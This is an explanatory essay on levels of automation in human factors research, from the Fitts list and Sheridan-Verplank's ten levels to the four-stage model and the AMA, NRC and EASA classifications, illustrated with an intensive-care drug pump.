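# Levels of automation and autonomy: what changes for people when a machine moves from assisting to deciding

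## Automation, autonomy and the human supervisor

Automation means that a machine carries out a function that a person used to do or could do. Examples include an autopilot that holds an aircraft's altitude and software that reads a chest scan. Automation rarely removes people altogether. Someone usually stays to read the machine's display, accept or refuse its advice, or step in when it fails. Since the Second World War, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have examined how well people do this. They order arrangements by the machine's share of the work, from a device that only sharpens what a person sees to a system that decides and acts while the person watches. They then study how human performance changes as that share grows.

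Picture an intensive care ward with a computer system that can do four things for a patient after surgery:

- (a) it flags abnormal signs, such as a falling blood pressure or a rising temperature;
- (b) it combines the signs into a diagnosis, say septic shock, a collapse of the circulation that an infection can cause;
- (c) it recommends a treatment, in this case a drug that tightens the blood vessels;
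- (d) it delivers the drug through a pump, and raises or lowers the rate as the pressure changes.

The hospital could install the flags alone, the flags and the diagnosis, or the whole system. With the flags alone, the staff still have to work out what is wrong and what to do. With the whole system, a nurse may have almost nothing to do for hours. If a pressure sensor then slips, the nurse may have a few minutes to notice that the pump is giving the wrong dose.

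### Automation and autonomy

In the textbook chapter *Automation*, Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025) use a definition broad enough to cover functions that a human operator "conceivably could" have carried out, wholly or in part. This breadth is useful because it includes an infusion pump that adjusts a drip every few seconds, which no nurse ever did but one could in principle.

"Autonomy" is a more confusing term because it has two meanings. The first concerns how a system's behaviour is determined. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies report for the US Air Force's research laboratory, uses "autonomy" in its glossary for systems that can respond to situations nobody explicitly programmed or anticipated. Ordinary automation follows fixed mechanics or defined rules. The second meaning concerns how far a system runs without people. It appears in the same glossary under "automation",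 where a fully automated task counts as autonomous and a semi-automated one needs human oversight.

Autonomy can mean a system's ability to handle cases its designers did not foresee, or the extent to which they meant it to operate without human involvement. The second meaning is more useful for working out what is left for people to do. In that sense, a pump that runs a fixed schedule all night in an empty room is more autonomous than a diagnostic model that learned from a million patient records. The model can handle unforeseen cases, but it changes nothing until a doctor reads its output, whereas the pump needs nobody.

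How software acquired its behaviour still matters to the people around it. The National Academies committee noted that people often cannot inspect the features and logic that machine-learning software uses, which makes its errors harder to foresee. The committee nevertheless treated AI as a highly capable form of automation, so it drew on some forty years of research into systems such as autopilots and control rooms. The view that this research also applies to AI is partly an assumption, and the committee asked for new studies where it might not hold for machine learning.

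### Dividing the work

Engineers use the term "function allocation" for choosing which jobs to give the machine. The best-known document on the subject is a 1951 report on the future of American air traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. In it, Fitts and nine co-authors compared people with the machines of their day in eleven statements, which later writers named the Fitts list.

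| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising | Holding information briefly, then erasing it |
| Long-term memory, and recalling the relevant part | Deduction and calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
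| Judgment | |

Taken literally, the list implies that a designer should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. On the ward, the pump would make the constant small adjustments and the doctor would still make the diagnosis. The approach is nicknamed MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at" (*The ironies of human factors*, 2025). It has lasted well, and in *Fitts' List Revisited*, Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025) were still studying how to allocate functions, in their case between a person and a robot in a shared physical task.

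The Fitts list's column of human strengths is now badly out of date. De Winter and Dodou defended the list in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (2011), but conceded that machine learning had already given computers a form of inductive reasoning, and that computers could beat people at chess and, in some circumstances, at recognising faces. Machines have since taken over much more of that column. Fitts and his co-authors had warned that nobody could foresee what engineers might build.

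Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, argued that updating the list would not help, because the method is based on the assumption that a machine can take over a person's task and leave everything else unchanged. In their view, automation transforms the work, and people have to adapt their skills and routines to it. A nurse who adjusts the drip by hand sees how strongly the patient responds to each adjustment. Once the pump does the adjusting, the nurse loses that running knowledge and gains a new task, checking the pump, which is in neither column of the list.

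De Winter and Dodou reply that the list works as a theory of which functions end up automated, and that an engineer can't decide whether to automate a particular function by thinking of people and machines as partners. They also point out that Fitts and his colleagues foresaw much of the trouble in 1951. Fitts and his colleagues urged "great caution" about assuming that people can monitor complex automatic machines and take over at a breakdown, and they expected pilots who relied on the autopilot to lose some of their manual skill. They proposed that machines should monitor people instead. Fitts became less attached to the list than his defenders are, and in 1962 he called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

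The list is a reasonably good rough description of what engineers have automated. It fails as a method for designing someone's job because, as Dekker and Woods argue, comparing abilities leaves out what the person will be doing all day afterwards. Dekker and Woods offered an argument, but experiments are needed to find out how much the remaining work changes and whether the change does harm.

Many designers divide work between people and machines without comparing their abilities. Hornbæk and colleagues describe two other strategies, which are to automate everything the technology allows or to choose the most economical division. Under the first, people are left with the tasks that designers found too hard or too expensive to automate. This is part of why the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that more advanced automation makes the human contribution more crucial.

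### Supervisory control

The engineer Thomas Sheridan gave the resulting job its usual name, supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define it as the human activity of initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. The name comes from a comparison with an office, where a manager gives general directions and staff turn them into detailed actions and send back summaries. A supervisor of machines likewise sees the process mostly through what the machines report.

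The work has five steps, which on the ward would go roughly like this:

1. **Plan.** The doctor decides what blood pressure to aim for and when to stop the drug.
2. **Instruct.** The nurse enters the target and the dose limits into the pump.
3. **Monitor.** The nurse watches the pressure and the dose, and makes small corrections to the settings.
4. **Intervene.** If something goes wrong, the nurse stops the automatic control and sets the rate by hand.
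5. **Learn.** The staff use what happened to set better limits for the next patient.

The steps run at different speeds. The supervisor monitors and makes small corrections in a fast loop, intervenes and re-instructs the machine less often, and applies the lessons to planning more slowly still. In the short essay *Automation*, Sheridan also counts diagnosis as a separate step between monitoring and intervening. This is sensible, because a nurse who notices that the pressure reading is falling still has to find out whether the patient or the sensor is at fault, and the two call for opposite responses.

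Much of the economic appeal of automation is that one supervisor can oversee several machines. But the supervisor cannot follow everything at once and has to sample, looking at one pump, for example, while the others run.

### Situation awareness

To intervene well, a supervisor has to know what is going on. Researchers call this situation awareness, and most of them follow the three-part definition of Mica Endsley, a specialist in the field:

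- **Perception** of the relevant facts. The nurse sees that the blood pressure is low and that the pump has been raising the dose.
- **Comprehension** of what they mean. The pressure has not responded to the higher dose, so the drug may not be reaching the patient.
- **Projection** of what comes next. Unless someone checks the line, the pressure will keep falling.

A nurse can read every number correctly and still miss what the numbers mean together.

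The best-supported way to measure situation awareness is the *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)*, which Endsley (1988) introduced. While a participant works in a simulator, the experimenter freezes the simulation at a random moment, hides the displays and asks questions such as what the patient's blood pressure is, which pump is close to its limit, and what will happen in the next five minutes if nobody acts. The experimenter then scores the answers against the true state of the simulation. The random timing keeps participants from preparing, and asking immediately avoids the forgetting, reconstruction and over-generalisation that affect later recall.

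An interruption might disturb the work. In *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley reported two studies in which it did not, though Endsley invented the method being tested. Broader support comes from *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of fourteen earlier reviews that together covered at least 477 studies. It identified 38 measurement tools, most of them with little evidence behind them. SAGAT had the most extensive evidence of validity, but there were complaints that it is awkward to use. Self-rating questionnaires are far easier to run, but most comparisons found no significant correlation between people's ratings of their own awareness and their answers to direct questions, as might be expected, since people do not know what they have missed.

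Some critics call the concept of situation awareness circular, because investigators blame a pilot's mistake on lost awareness and then cite the mistake as evidence that he had lost it. Experimenters can avoid this by pausing a simulation to ask questions, which lets them score awareness separately from the outcome. An accident report that blames "lost awareness" often relies on the circular reasoning, and deserves less weight. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of results) covering 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between awareness and how well people did the task, so even a sound measure is only a partial guide to performance.

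### Mental workload

Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task uses. Designers often automate to reduce it, but too little workload can be as much of a problem as too much. The National Academies committee describes a common pattern in which people grow bored or turn to other tasks while the automation works, then face a sudden spike in workload that overstretches them.

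The usual measure is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at NASA in the 1980s. After a task, participants rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and their own performance, where a high number means that they think they did badly. They then go through all fifteen possible pairs of the six and pick, from each pair, the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of picks is that item's weight. With ratings *r* and weights *w*, the overall score is

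W = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15.

Suppose a nurse rates mental demand 80, time pressure 70, effort 60, frustration 40, performance 30 and physical demand 10, and the pairings give these items weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The weighted score is 970 / 15, or about 65. Many researchers skip the pairings and average the six ratings, which here gives about 48. Scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both teams calculated them the same way. A single rating at the end of a session can also hide a spike in workload, because the nurse has to summarize several quiet hours and ten frantic minutes in one set of numbers.

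### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the repeated cycle of sensing the state of a process, deciding what to do and acting. A person is *in the loop* when the cycle cannot finish without them, for example when a doctor must approve a recommended dose before it is given.

A person is *on the loop* when the cycle runs by itself and the person oversees it and can stop or change it. Many writers use the phrase for anyone who could veto an action in time. The National Academies glossary reserves it for systems so fast, or working in such volume, that nobody expects a person to catch an error before it happens. Under that definition, the person can only switch the automation off or change how it behaves from then on. The pump falls somewhere between the two definitions, because a nurse could not veto each small change of rate but could well catch a dose that creeps upward over an hour.

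*Out of the loop* sometimes means only that no person takes part. In research on automation, it more often describes someone who is still formally in charge but, after a stretch in which the machine has done the work, is slower to detect and understand a problem. A doctor who approves every recommended dose with hardly a glance is formally in the loop, but may know very little about the patient when the recommendations stop making sense.

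## Scales of automation: levels, stages and degrees

A doctor who approves each dose and a nurse who glances at a pump once an hour are both supervising a machine, but the nurse's machine does much more of the job. The best-known scale for describing this difference came from work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people can remotely control undersea vehicles and mechanical arms. Nobody at the time knew how to build robots that needed no operator. According to Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Sheridan and Verplank suggested levels of automation as a way to get some of the benefits of full autonomy without waiting for it.

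### The ten levels

The original table was three pages long. Most later writers use a shortened list that describes only what the computer does. Spelling out who chooses, who acts and what the computer tells the person makes the differences between the levels easier to see.

| Level | What the computer does | Who chooses | Who acts | What the person hears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Person | Person | Nothing |
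| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Person | Person | All the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Person, from the shortlist | Person | The shortlist |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Person | Person | The suggestion |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Computer, with the person's approval | Computer | The suggestion, beforehand |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Computer, unless the person objects | Computer | The plan, beforehand |
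| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Computer | Computer | A report every time |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Computer | Computer | A report on request |
| 9 | Acts, and determines for itself whether to report | Computer | Computer | Whatever the computer selects |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Computer | Computer | Nothing |

At levels 1 to 4, the person acts, and the computer only changes how the options are presented. Suppose a nurse is deciding whether to raise the dose of a blood-pressure drug delivered by a pump. The software might show every possible rate, a shortlist or a single rate, but the nurse still sets the pump. At level 5, the nurse presses a button to approve the change, and the pump adjusts the rate itself.

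Moving from level 5 to level 6 reverses what happens when nobody responds. If a colleague calls the nurse away to another bed, a level 5 pump leaves the dose alone, while a level 6 pump changes it. Pumps at levels 7, 8 and 9 would all treat the patient the same way and differ only in their reporting.

The scale therefore measures help with choosing at some levels, authority to act at others, and reporting at others. Its numbers only rank the levels. Nothing suggests that the step from 5 to 6 matters as much as the step from 8 to 9, so it makes little sense to average levels or to call level 8 twice as automated as level 4.

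The original table distinguished these things more clearly than the short list does. Johnson and colleagues describe it as breaking each level into requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it, and telling the person. Arrows showed which of the person's steps led to which of the computer's. The title also limited the table to "a single elemental decisive step". One change of dose is such a step, but a whole ward system makes many of them, and it might raise the dose at level 6 but stop the drug only at level 5. Later researchers dropped the limit and applied the levels to entire systems. In 2000 Sheridan remarked that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected".

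### Four stages, each with its own level

The ten levels barely cover a machine that watches or interprets but proposes nothing. Endsley and the engineer David Kaber addressed part of this gap in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Their taxonomy divides the control of a process into four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. Each function can go to the person, the computer or both, which makes 81 arrangements possible. Endsley and Kaber named ten of them, from manual control to full automation.

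Two of the ten levels show why the extra detail is useful. Under "batch processing", the person thinks up the options and selects one, and the computer carries it out. Under "rigid system", the computer generates the options, the person must pick one, and the computer carries it out. The person makes the choice in both, but a doctor using a rigid system can't order a drug that the software has left off the list.

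Endsley and Kaber tested the taxonomy on thirty people in a simulated control task. Performance was significantly worse when the person and computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone. This was one task and a small group, but it suggests that sharing a function may not produce results between those of manual and automatic control.

The model that most researchers now start from is that of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. It also has four parts, which later writers usually call stages:

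1. **Information acquisition**: sensing, filtering and highlighting data.
2. **Information analysis**: combining data into an assessment, such as a diagnosis or a forecast.
3. **Decision and action selection**: choosing what to do.
4. **Action implementation**: doing it.

Compared with Endsley and Kaber's list, the model separates gathering information from interpreting it, and combines generating and selecting options in one stage. The larger change is that each stage has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. A system is therefore described by four levels instead of the single number used in the older scale.

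Here are profiles of three systems the hospital could install, simplified to three levels per stage (none, low and high).

| Stage | Alarm system | Diagnostic system | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Low: highlights abnormal readings | High: picks out the readings that matter | High: the same |
| Analysing it | None | High: names one diagnosis | High: the same |
| Selecting an action | None | None | High: picks drug and dose, subject to a veto |
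| Carrying it out | None | None | High: the pump adjusts its own rate |

The levels are largely independent of each other. A doctor could make the diagnosis without help and then leave the dosing to the machine, which would give a profile of none, none, high and high. A machine could also make the diagnosis fully automatically and pass it to a doctor, who chooses and gives the treatment by hand.

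Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model to help engineers choose a profile as well as describe one. The designer proposes a level for each stage and first considers what it would do to the people involved. The main concerns are:

- **mental workload**, which may fall too far or jump at the wrong moment;
- **situation awareness**, since people may lose track of a process that they no longer run;
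- **complacency**, which means checking the automation less than its reliability warrants;
- **skill**, which may fade without practice.

The designer considers secondary criteria only after that step. The main ones are how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its errors would be. Either step may lead the designer to revise the profile.

The harm an error would do can justify different levels of automation at different stages, even if the software is wrong equally often at each. A false alarm sends the nurse to the bedside unnecessarily, whereas a wrong dose may kill the patient. The hospital might therefore accept a high level of automation for the alarms and insist that a doctor approve every change in medication.

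The abstract describes the model as "an objective basis" for such choices, which seems too strong. The model gives a sensible list of things to examine but no rule for trading them off, so a designer who finds that full automation cuts workload but erodes skill still has to judge which matters more. The method also needs predictions of workload and awareness for a system that doesn't yet exist. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning, who run simulator studies of industrial control rooms, quote a 1985 statement that the data needed for function allocation "do not now exist, and they probably never will". They think this is still largely true.

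### Degree of automation

A profile is harder to use than a single number if the aim is to compare whole systems. Researchers therefore combine stages and levels into a *degree of automation*, which ranks systems by three rules. All else being equal:

1. a higher level at the same stage is more automation;
2. a later stage at the same level is more automation;
3. higher levels combined with automation at more stages are more automation.

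By these rules, the diagnostic system has a higher degree of automation than the alarm system, because it does more at the first stage and also works at the second. The full system has a higher degree than either. The rules rank the systems but do not measure how far apart they are.

Some pairs cannot be ranked. Suppose the hospital is choosing between two simpler products. One works at the analysis stage at a high level, naming a single diagnosis and recommending nothing. The other makes no diagnosis and works at the selection stage at a low level, listing six drugs doctors commonly give for low blood pressure. The diagnostic product has the higher level and the drug list has the later stage, so the first two rules rank them in opposite orders.

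Numerical scores don't settle which of the two is more automated. If a low level counts as 1 and a high level as 2, and each is multiplied by a weight for its stage (*a* for analysis, *s* for selection), the diagnostic product scores 2*a* and the drug list scores *s*. The second rule requires only that *s* be larger than *a*, so the diagnostic product is more automated if *s* is 1.5*a*, and the drug list is if *s* is 3*a*. The choice between such weights is arbitrary, and so are the values 1 and 2, because a "high" level need not be twice a "low" one.

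An experiment could show which of the two products does more harm to a doctor's situation awareness, but their order might be reversed for workload. Degree of automation can rank two systems when one does everything the other does and more, or does the same amount at a later stage, but it cannot rank every product on the market.

In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) uses degree of automation to model a trade-off in which more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the machine fails. There has also been much argument about whether the scales describe real machines well, which is a separate question from whether experiments support the trade-off.

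### Levels in cockpits and on drilling rigs

Several airlines wrote policies that ranked the use of cockpit automation as a simple hierarchy of levels. A modern airliner has an autopilot that steers, an autothrottle that controls engine power, a flight director that shows the pilot where to steer, and a flight management system that works out the route. Pilots can select these functions independently and in different combinations. After training crews and flying under the policies, several airlines concluded that the policies "assumed a linear hierarchy that does not exist", according to a 2013 working group reporting to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, quoted by Jamieson and Skraaning. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots use whichever combination suited the situation.

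Four functions that pilots can switch on or off separately give sixteen combinations, but a scale that adds one function at a time includes only five. A pilot who steers by hand with the autothrottle on is neither above nor below one who uses the autopilot and works the throttles by hand. The airlines had every reason to make their own policies work, so their decision to give them up after using them is good evidence against levels as an operating rule.

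The evidence from oil drilling is more anecdotal, but it comes from people with a practical need for such a tool. A technical group of petroleum engineers spent five or six meetings on the Sheridan-Verplank and Endsley-Kaber scales. At a workshop in 2014, the group's speaker asked whether anyone present found the idea useful, and nobody did. Jamieson, who was in the audience, was surprised and asked whether he had understood correctly. The speaker replied that the engineers considered levels an abstraction that was not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation.

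Kaliardos (2022), who works at the FAA, explains in *Enough Fluff* that the agency's specialists also do not use levels of automation when they approve a new aircraft design, because such categories hide the details that determine whether the design is safe. Instead, they may go through hundreds of functions, looking at what each does, how the manufacturer has implemented it and what it assumes about the crew. Kaliardos makes a similar point about the six levels of driving automation, which compress at least 24 distinct functional states into a single line.

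Kaliardos also finds the middle categories vague. One FAA plan for urban air taxis describes the human as "within", "on" or "over" the loop. A human "on" the loop supervises and can take full control when necessary, as pilots already do in many aircraft. A human "over" the loop is informed by the automation when to act, as cockpit alerts do today. An ordinary airliner seems to fit at least two of the three categories. Kaliardos accepts that such categories can describe a general trend, and objects mainly to their use in design and approval.

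The four-stage model partly avoids these criticisms, because an engineer could profile the autopilot, the autothrottle and other functions separately without ranking them. But four functions with four stages each need sixteen entries, and a whole aircraft needs far more. Jamieson and Skraaning warn that such a description can become so specific to one system that it no longer supports general predictions about people, which were the reason for having the scales.

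### Interdependence and human control

Johnson and colleagues doubt that the levels form an order at all, which they consider a deeper problem than a lack of detail. If software filters the options it offers a doctor, and the doctor has no other way to learn what they are, the software may hold more of the power, even though offering options looks like a lesser role than choosing among them. They also point out that a machine at level 6 could be fully autonomous in one sense, because it can carry out every part of a task without help, and have no autonomy in another, because it acts only when a person starts it and lets it proceed.

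In their alternative, *coactive design*, the designer starts by listing, for each step, what the person does, what the machine does, and what each needs from the other. To approve a dose, for instance, a nurse needs the proposed dose, the reasoning behind it, and some indication of how confident the software is. The software needs the approval and any limits the nurse wants to impose. Some dependencies are "hard", meaning the work stops without them, and others are "soft", such as a message that the infusion is running late. Johnson and colleagues suggest that good support for soft dependencies separates great teams from good ones, although they offer this as an observation, not an experimental result.

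For someone building a system, this analysis is more informative than "level 5", because two level 5 pumps could show the nurse entirely different information before requesting approval. But it yields a separate table for each system and no way to rank the systems, so it is much less useful for pooling forty experiments to find out whether people do worse as the machine does more of the work.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, also rejects the single line, for a different reason. The ten levels imply that any increase in automation must reduce human control. Shneiderman, a computer scientist, would measure the two separately, on two axes:

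| | Low human control | High human control |
|---|---|---|
| **High automation** | Airbags, pacemakers | Surgical robots, well-designed cameras |
| **Low automation** | Mousetraps, land mines | Riding a bicycle, playing the piano |

Shneiderman argues that designers should usually aim for high automation with high human control, especially for complex tasks that nobody fully understands. Low human control suits devices such as airbags, which have to act before anyone could intervene. Both automation and human control can be excessive. Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX software that could push the plane's nose down based on data from one sensor. The manual did not mention the software, and the pilots had no training in overriding it.

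The ten levels do not capture how a surgical robot works. It turns the surgeon's hand movements into finer ones, so the machine does a great deal while the surgeon still chooses every cut. The four-stage model can describe this as high automation of implementation and almost none of selection. Shneiderman objects that the stages still imply that full automation is the goal. Many readers may have taken them that way, but Sheridan and Verplank did not present full automation as the goal in their 1978 report. They expected the need for interaction between people and computers to grow as computers improved.

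Control and automation are also independent only up to a point. A nurse who sets the target pressure, the dose limits and the conditions for stopping has a lot of control over a highly automated pump. But for any one change of dose, either the nurse selects the rate or the pump does. Shneiderman's argument is therefore convincing for whole systems but much weaker for the single decisive step that Sheridan and Verplank describe.

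The two sets of critics disagree about what should replace the levels. Johnson and colleagues want machines that function more like teammates. Shneiderman says that computers "are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners", and wants them to be powerful tools with clear controls and a human who is plainly responsible.

### What the defenders concede

The argument culminated in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, which Kaber opened with a partial defence of levels. He accepted that experiments on levels had given inconsistent results. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he wanted to keep levels anyway because they are convenient and nobody has anything better to offer designers. He proposed adding detail to them by describing how people respond at each level.

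Jamieson and Skraaning answer that researchers should be willing to drop a theory whose predictions fail, even with no replacement ready. They suspect the concepts are at fault, in which case refining them will not help. This reply is fair if levels are a theory of human performance, but it is weaker if they are a vocabulary, because engineers still need a way to say that a pump needs approval before it runs.

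Wickens replied in the same exchange that simplifying the degree-of-automation model in some respects and elaborating it in others would meet some of Kaber's concerns. Sheridan was more pessimistic. In a commentary quoted in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he wrote that a science of function allocation "may be an unachievable objective" and that designing large systems would remain mostly a matter of experience, art, and trial and error.

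A year later, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (Kaber, 2019) gave levels a narrower role. At the concept phase, designers would use them to identify feasible ways of dividing the work, and would use degree of automation to consider what happens when the machine fails. They would add coactive design during detailed design, because it needs information about the planned workflow that they lack at the start. For prototype tests and daily operation, Kaber relied mainly on other methods, including observing the shortcuts people develop once they have the system. Kaber thus conceded much of what the critics wanted. This narrower role seems about right, because a rough scale is useful before designers have worked out their options in detail.

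### Mixing levels in one system

Some recent designers assume that a system will have several levels at once. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) adapts an eight-level NASA scale to the control of a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. It names the levels, for example "task delegation" for level 4 and "goal delegation" for level 6, because people learn little from a number alone. It applies the levels to four steps (observe, orient, decide and act), which correspond roughly to the four stages.

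The team built one interface entirely at level 4 and another at level 6, and showed both to two naval experts in an increasingly urgent scenario. Neither level was clearly preferable throughout, and the team then designed a version that mixed them. The system gathers and interprets sensor data mostly at level 6, but the operator can still call up the unfiltered picture. It ranks possible actions at level 4, and the operator can overrule the ranking. Routine manoeuvres, such as keeping the boats apart, go ahead automatically, while critical actions wait for the operator. Two more experts reviewed this version, and the evaluations supported using different levels for different steps.

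Four experts' assessments of prototypes cannot show that mixed designs are safer. Van Tuijn and colleagues themselves warn that operators may lose track of who controls what, and that heavy automation of the early steps may lead them to rely too much on automation later on.

The design also shows why the old distinctions are still useful. It specifies "human-approved execution" for critical actions, but defines this as execution after either the operator approves or a visible countdown runs out. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, those are levels 5 and 6. If a busy operator never touches the screen, the boat would stay back under level 5 but go in under level 6.

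## What "enhancement" and "augmentation" mean

"Enhancement" and "augmentation" have no agreed definitions. Regulators in medicine, nuclear power and aviation all use some form of the word "augment", but place it at different points on the scale of automation. A hospital that buys an "augmentation" tool might get software that sorts readings, scores a patient's risk, or recommends a drug. An experiment on one kind of tool may reveal little about the others.

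Three working definitions make such products easier to compare:

- **Enhancement** is machine help that improves how a person sees or does a task and leaves the assessment to the person. On the ward, software that highlights a falling blood pressure is enhancement, because the staff still have to work out what it means.
- **Augmentation** is a machine-made assessment, score or recommendation that enters a decision a person still makes. Software that names septic shock is augmentation, and so is software that suggests a drug for it.
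- **Machine decision** is an arrangement in which the machine selects the action and a person approves it, can veto it, or only monitors.

The boundary between augmentation and machine decision falls between levels 4 and 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. From level 5, the pump itself sets the dose it suggested once the nurse approves. A nurse in a hurry may hardly notice the difference, but the boundary has to be drawn somewhere, and the nuclear and aviation regulators draw theirs in roughly the same place.

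### Medicine

The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the set of codes that US doctors use to report their services to insurers. An appendix to the codes sorts software into three categories, and the AMA's editorial panel revised it in May 2026. The categories in the AMA's *CPT Appendix S* are:

- **Assistive.** The software presents clinically relevant data without deriving a "parameter", such as a score, an index or a class. A doctor has to interpret the result and report on it.
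- **Augmentative.** The software derives a parameter that differs in kind from the input, but draws no conclusion from it. Adding or averaging the readings is not enough. The developer should also show that the result matches a measure already in clinical use or, if it is new, that it affects how doctors manage patients.
- **Autonomous.** The software interprets the data without a doctor's involvement, and it produces a diagnosis, recommends an action or starts one.

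The autonomous category has three levels. At Level I, the software makes a recommendation, which a doctor has to implement or reject. At Level II, it acts after giving the doctor a reasonable chance to stop it. At Level III, it acts and carries on unless a doctor intervenes.

Software that can only make recommendations is described as autonomous because, in the appendix's definitions, "automatically" refers to how the software gets from input to output. Level I software reaches its recommendation without a doctor's help, but the patient gets no treatment until a doctor agrees. It therefore has very little autonomy in the sense of how far a system operates without people.

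Most Level I software therefore counts as augmentation under the working definitions. The AMA's "augmentative" category is narrower. It covers software that produces a risk score but not software that makes a firm diagnosis or recommends a drug.

The panel revised the appendix partly because applicants and reviewers could not tell the categories apart, especially assistive and augmentative. The distinctions matter more now that the panel has accepted 43 codes classified this way, compared with one in 2021, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*.

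The AMA's earlier *Appendix S* (2025) defined assistive software as detecting data "without analysis or generated conclusions", yet its example was an algorithm that assesses the risk of heart dysfunction from an electrocardiogram. It is hard to see how software could assess a risk without analysing anything. The 2026 edition lists risk scores as augmentative, which seems to move such software up a category. But it also allows assistive software to use phrases such as "risk for" and "likelihood of", so a company whose program prints "high risk for heart dysfunction" could probably argue for either category.

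The blog Discoveries in Health Policy, which follows the coding process, has criticised the appendix more broadly. Its post *AMA's Appendix S* (2026) argues that the three categories are logically unstable because they classify by several criteria at once. It recommends starting again with three neutrally named classes, defined by rules that cannot overlap, and treating human control separately.

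The criticism is largely right. A product's category depends on what kind of output it gives, how elaborate the calculation is, what evidence supports it, and what the doctor has to do next, and these often but not always go together. For example, software that reports a patient's average blood pressure over 24 hours fits none of the three categories on a literal reading. The appendix defines a derived parameter as any quantitative or categorical output, which includes the average and so rules out the assistive category. The augmentative category requires more than averaging, and an average is not an autonomous interpretation. The panel presumably meant such software to be assistive.

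Software that sorts patients into "sepsis" and "no sepsis" could be called augmentative, because its output is a classification, or autonomous, because that output also looks like a diagnosis.

Nobody has published a test of how often reviewers disagree about such cases. In an April post about drafts of the revision, Discoveries in Health Policy (2026) proposed having four experts classify 20 or 30 examples, and predicted a "distressingly low" kappa. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Two reviewers who sorted 30 products at random into three equally common categories would agree on about 10. If they agreed on 20, kappa would be (20 − 10) / (30 − 10), or 0.5. The post acknowledged that there were no data, so its prediction is a guess, but the test would be cheap to run.

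### Nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drew up its scale before it had received many proposals to use AI in power plants, and calls the levels "notional". Its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, which covers fiscal years 2023 to 2027, sets them out as follows.

| Level | Who decides | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | No AI |
| 1, "insight" | Person, *assisted* by a machine | Optimisation, guidance and office processes that would not affect plant safety, security and control |
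| 2, "collaboration" | Person, *augmented* by a machine | Recommendations that could affect safety, security and control, which a person vets and carries out |
| 3, "operation" | Machine, supervised by a person | Decisions and operations that could affect safety, security and control |
| 4, "fully autonomous" | Machine | The same, with no reliance on a person |

An augmented decision here is one that follows a machine's recommendation, which the AMA would call autonomous.

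The difference between "assisted" and "augmented" also depends on what could go wrong. Suppose a program recommends the order in which to service a plant's pumps. It is at level 1 if the order could not affect safety, but probably at level 2 if some of the pumps cool the reactor, even though the engineer who reads the list may do the same work in both cases. This makes sense for a regulator, which should look harder at software that could cause an accident. It is less helpful for research on human performance, because a difference in performance between levels 1 and 2 could come from the stakes, the machine's role, or both.

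The scale also has no obvious place for software that makes an important assessment but recommends nothing. A display that diagnoses a leak in the cooling system could affect safety, which rules out level 1, but level 2 covers recommendations. The NRC would presumably treat the display as level 2.

The plan uses "autonomy" in both of the senses in the National Academies glossary. A footnote distinguishes automation, which follows prescribed rules, from autonomous systems, which have learned from data both when to act and what to do. By that definition, a reactor protection system is only automation, even though it acts without human approval. The level names, however, refer to how much the machine relies on people.

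### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, built its classification on the four-stage model of Parasuraman and colleagues. The version in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning has six levels:

- **1A, human augmentation:** the system supports the acquisition or analysis of information.
- **1B, human assistance:** the system supports the choice of an action.
- **2A, cooperation:** the system acts automatically, but the person directs it and can intervene in every action.
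- **2B, collaboration:** the system makes some decisions relatively independently, and person and system share authority.
- **3A, safeguarded automation:** the person can override the system only where safety or security requires it, after an alert.
- **3B, non-supervised automation:** no person takes part in the operation.

"Augmentation" is the lowest step on this list, below "assistance". The NRC has the two words the other way round.

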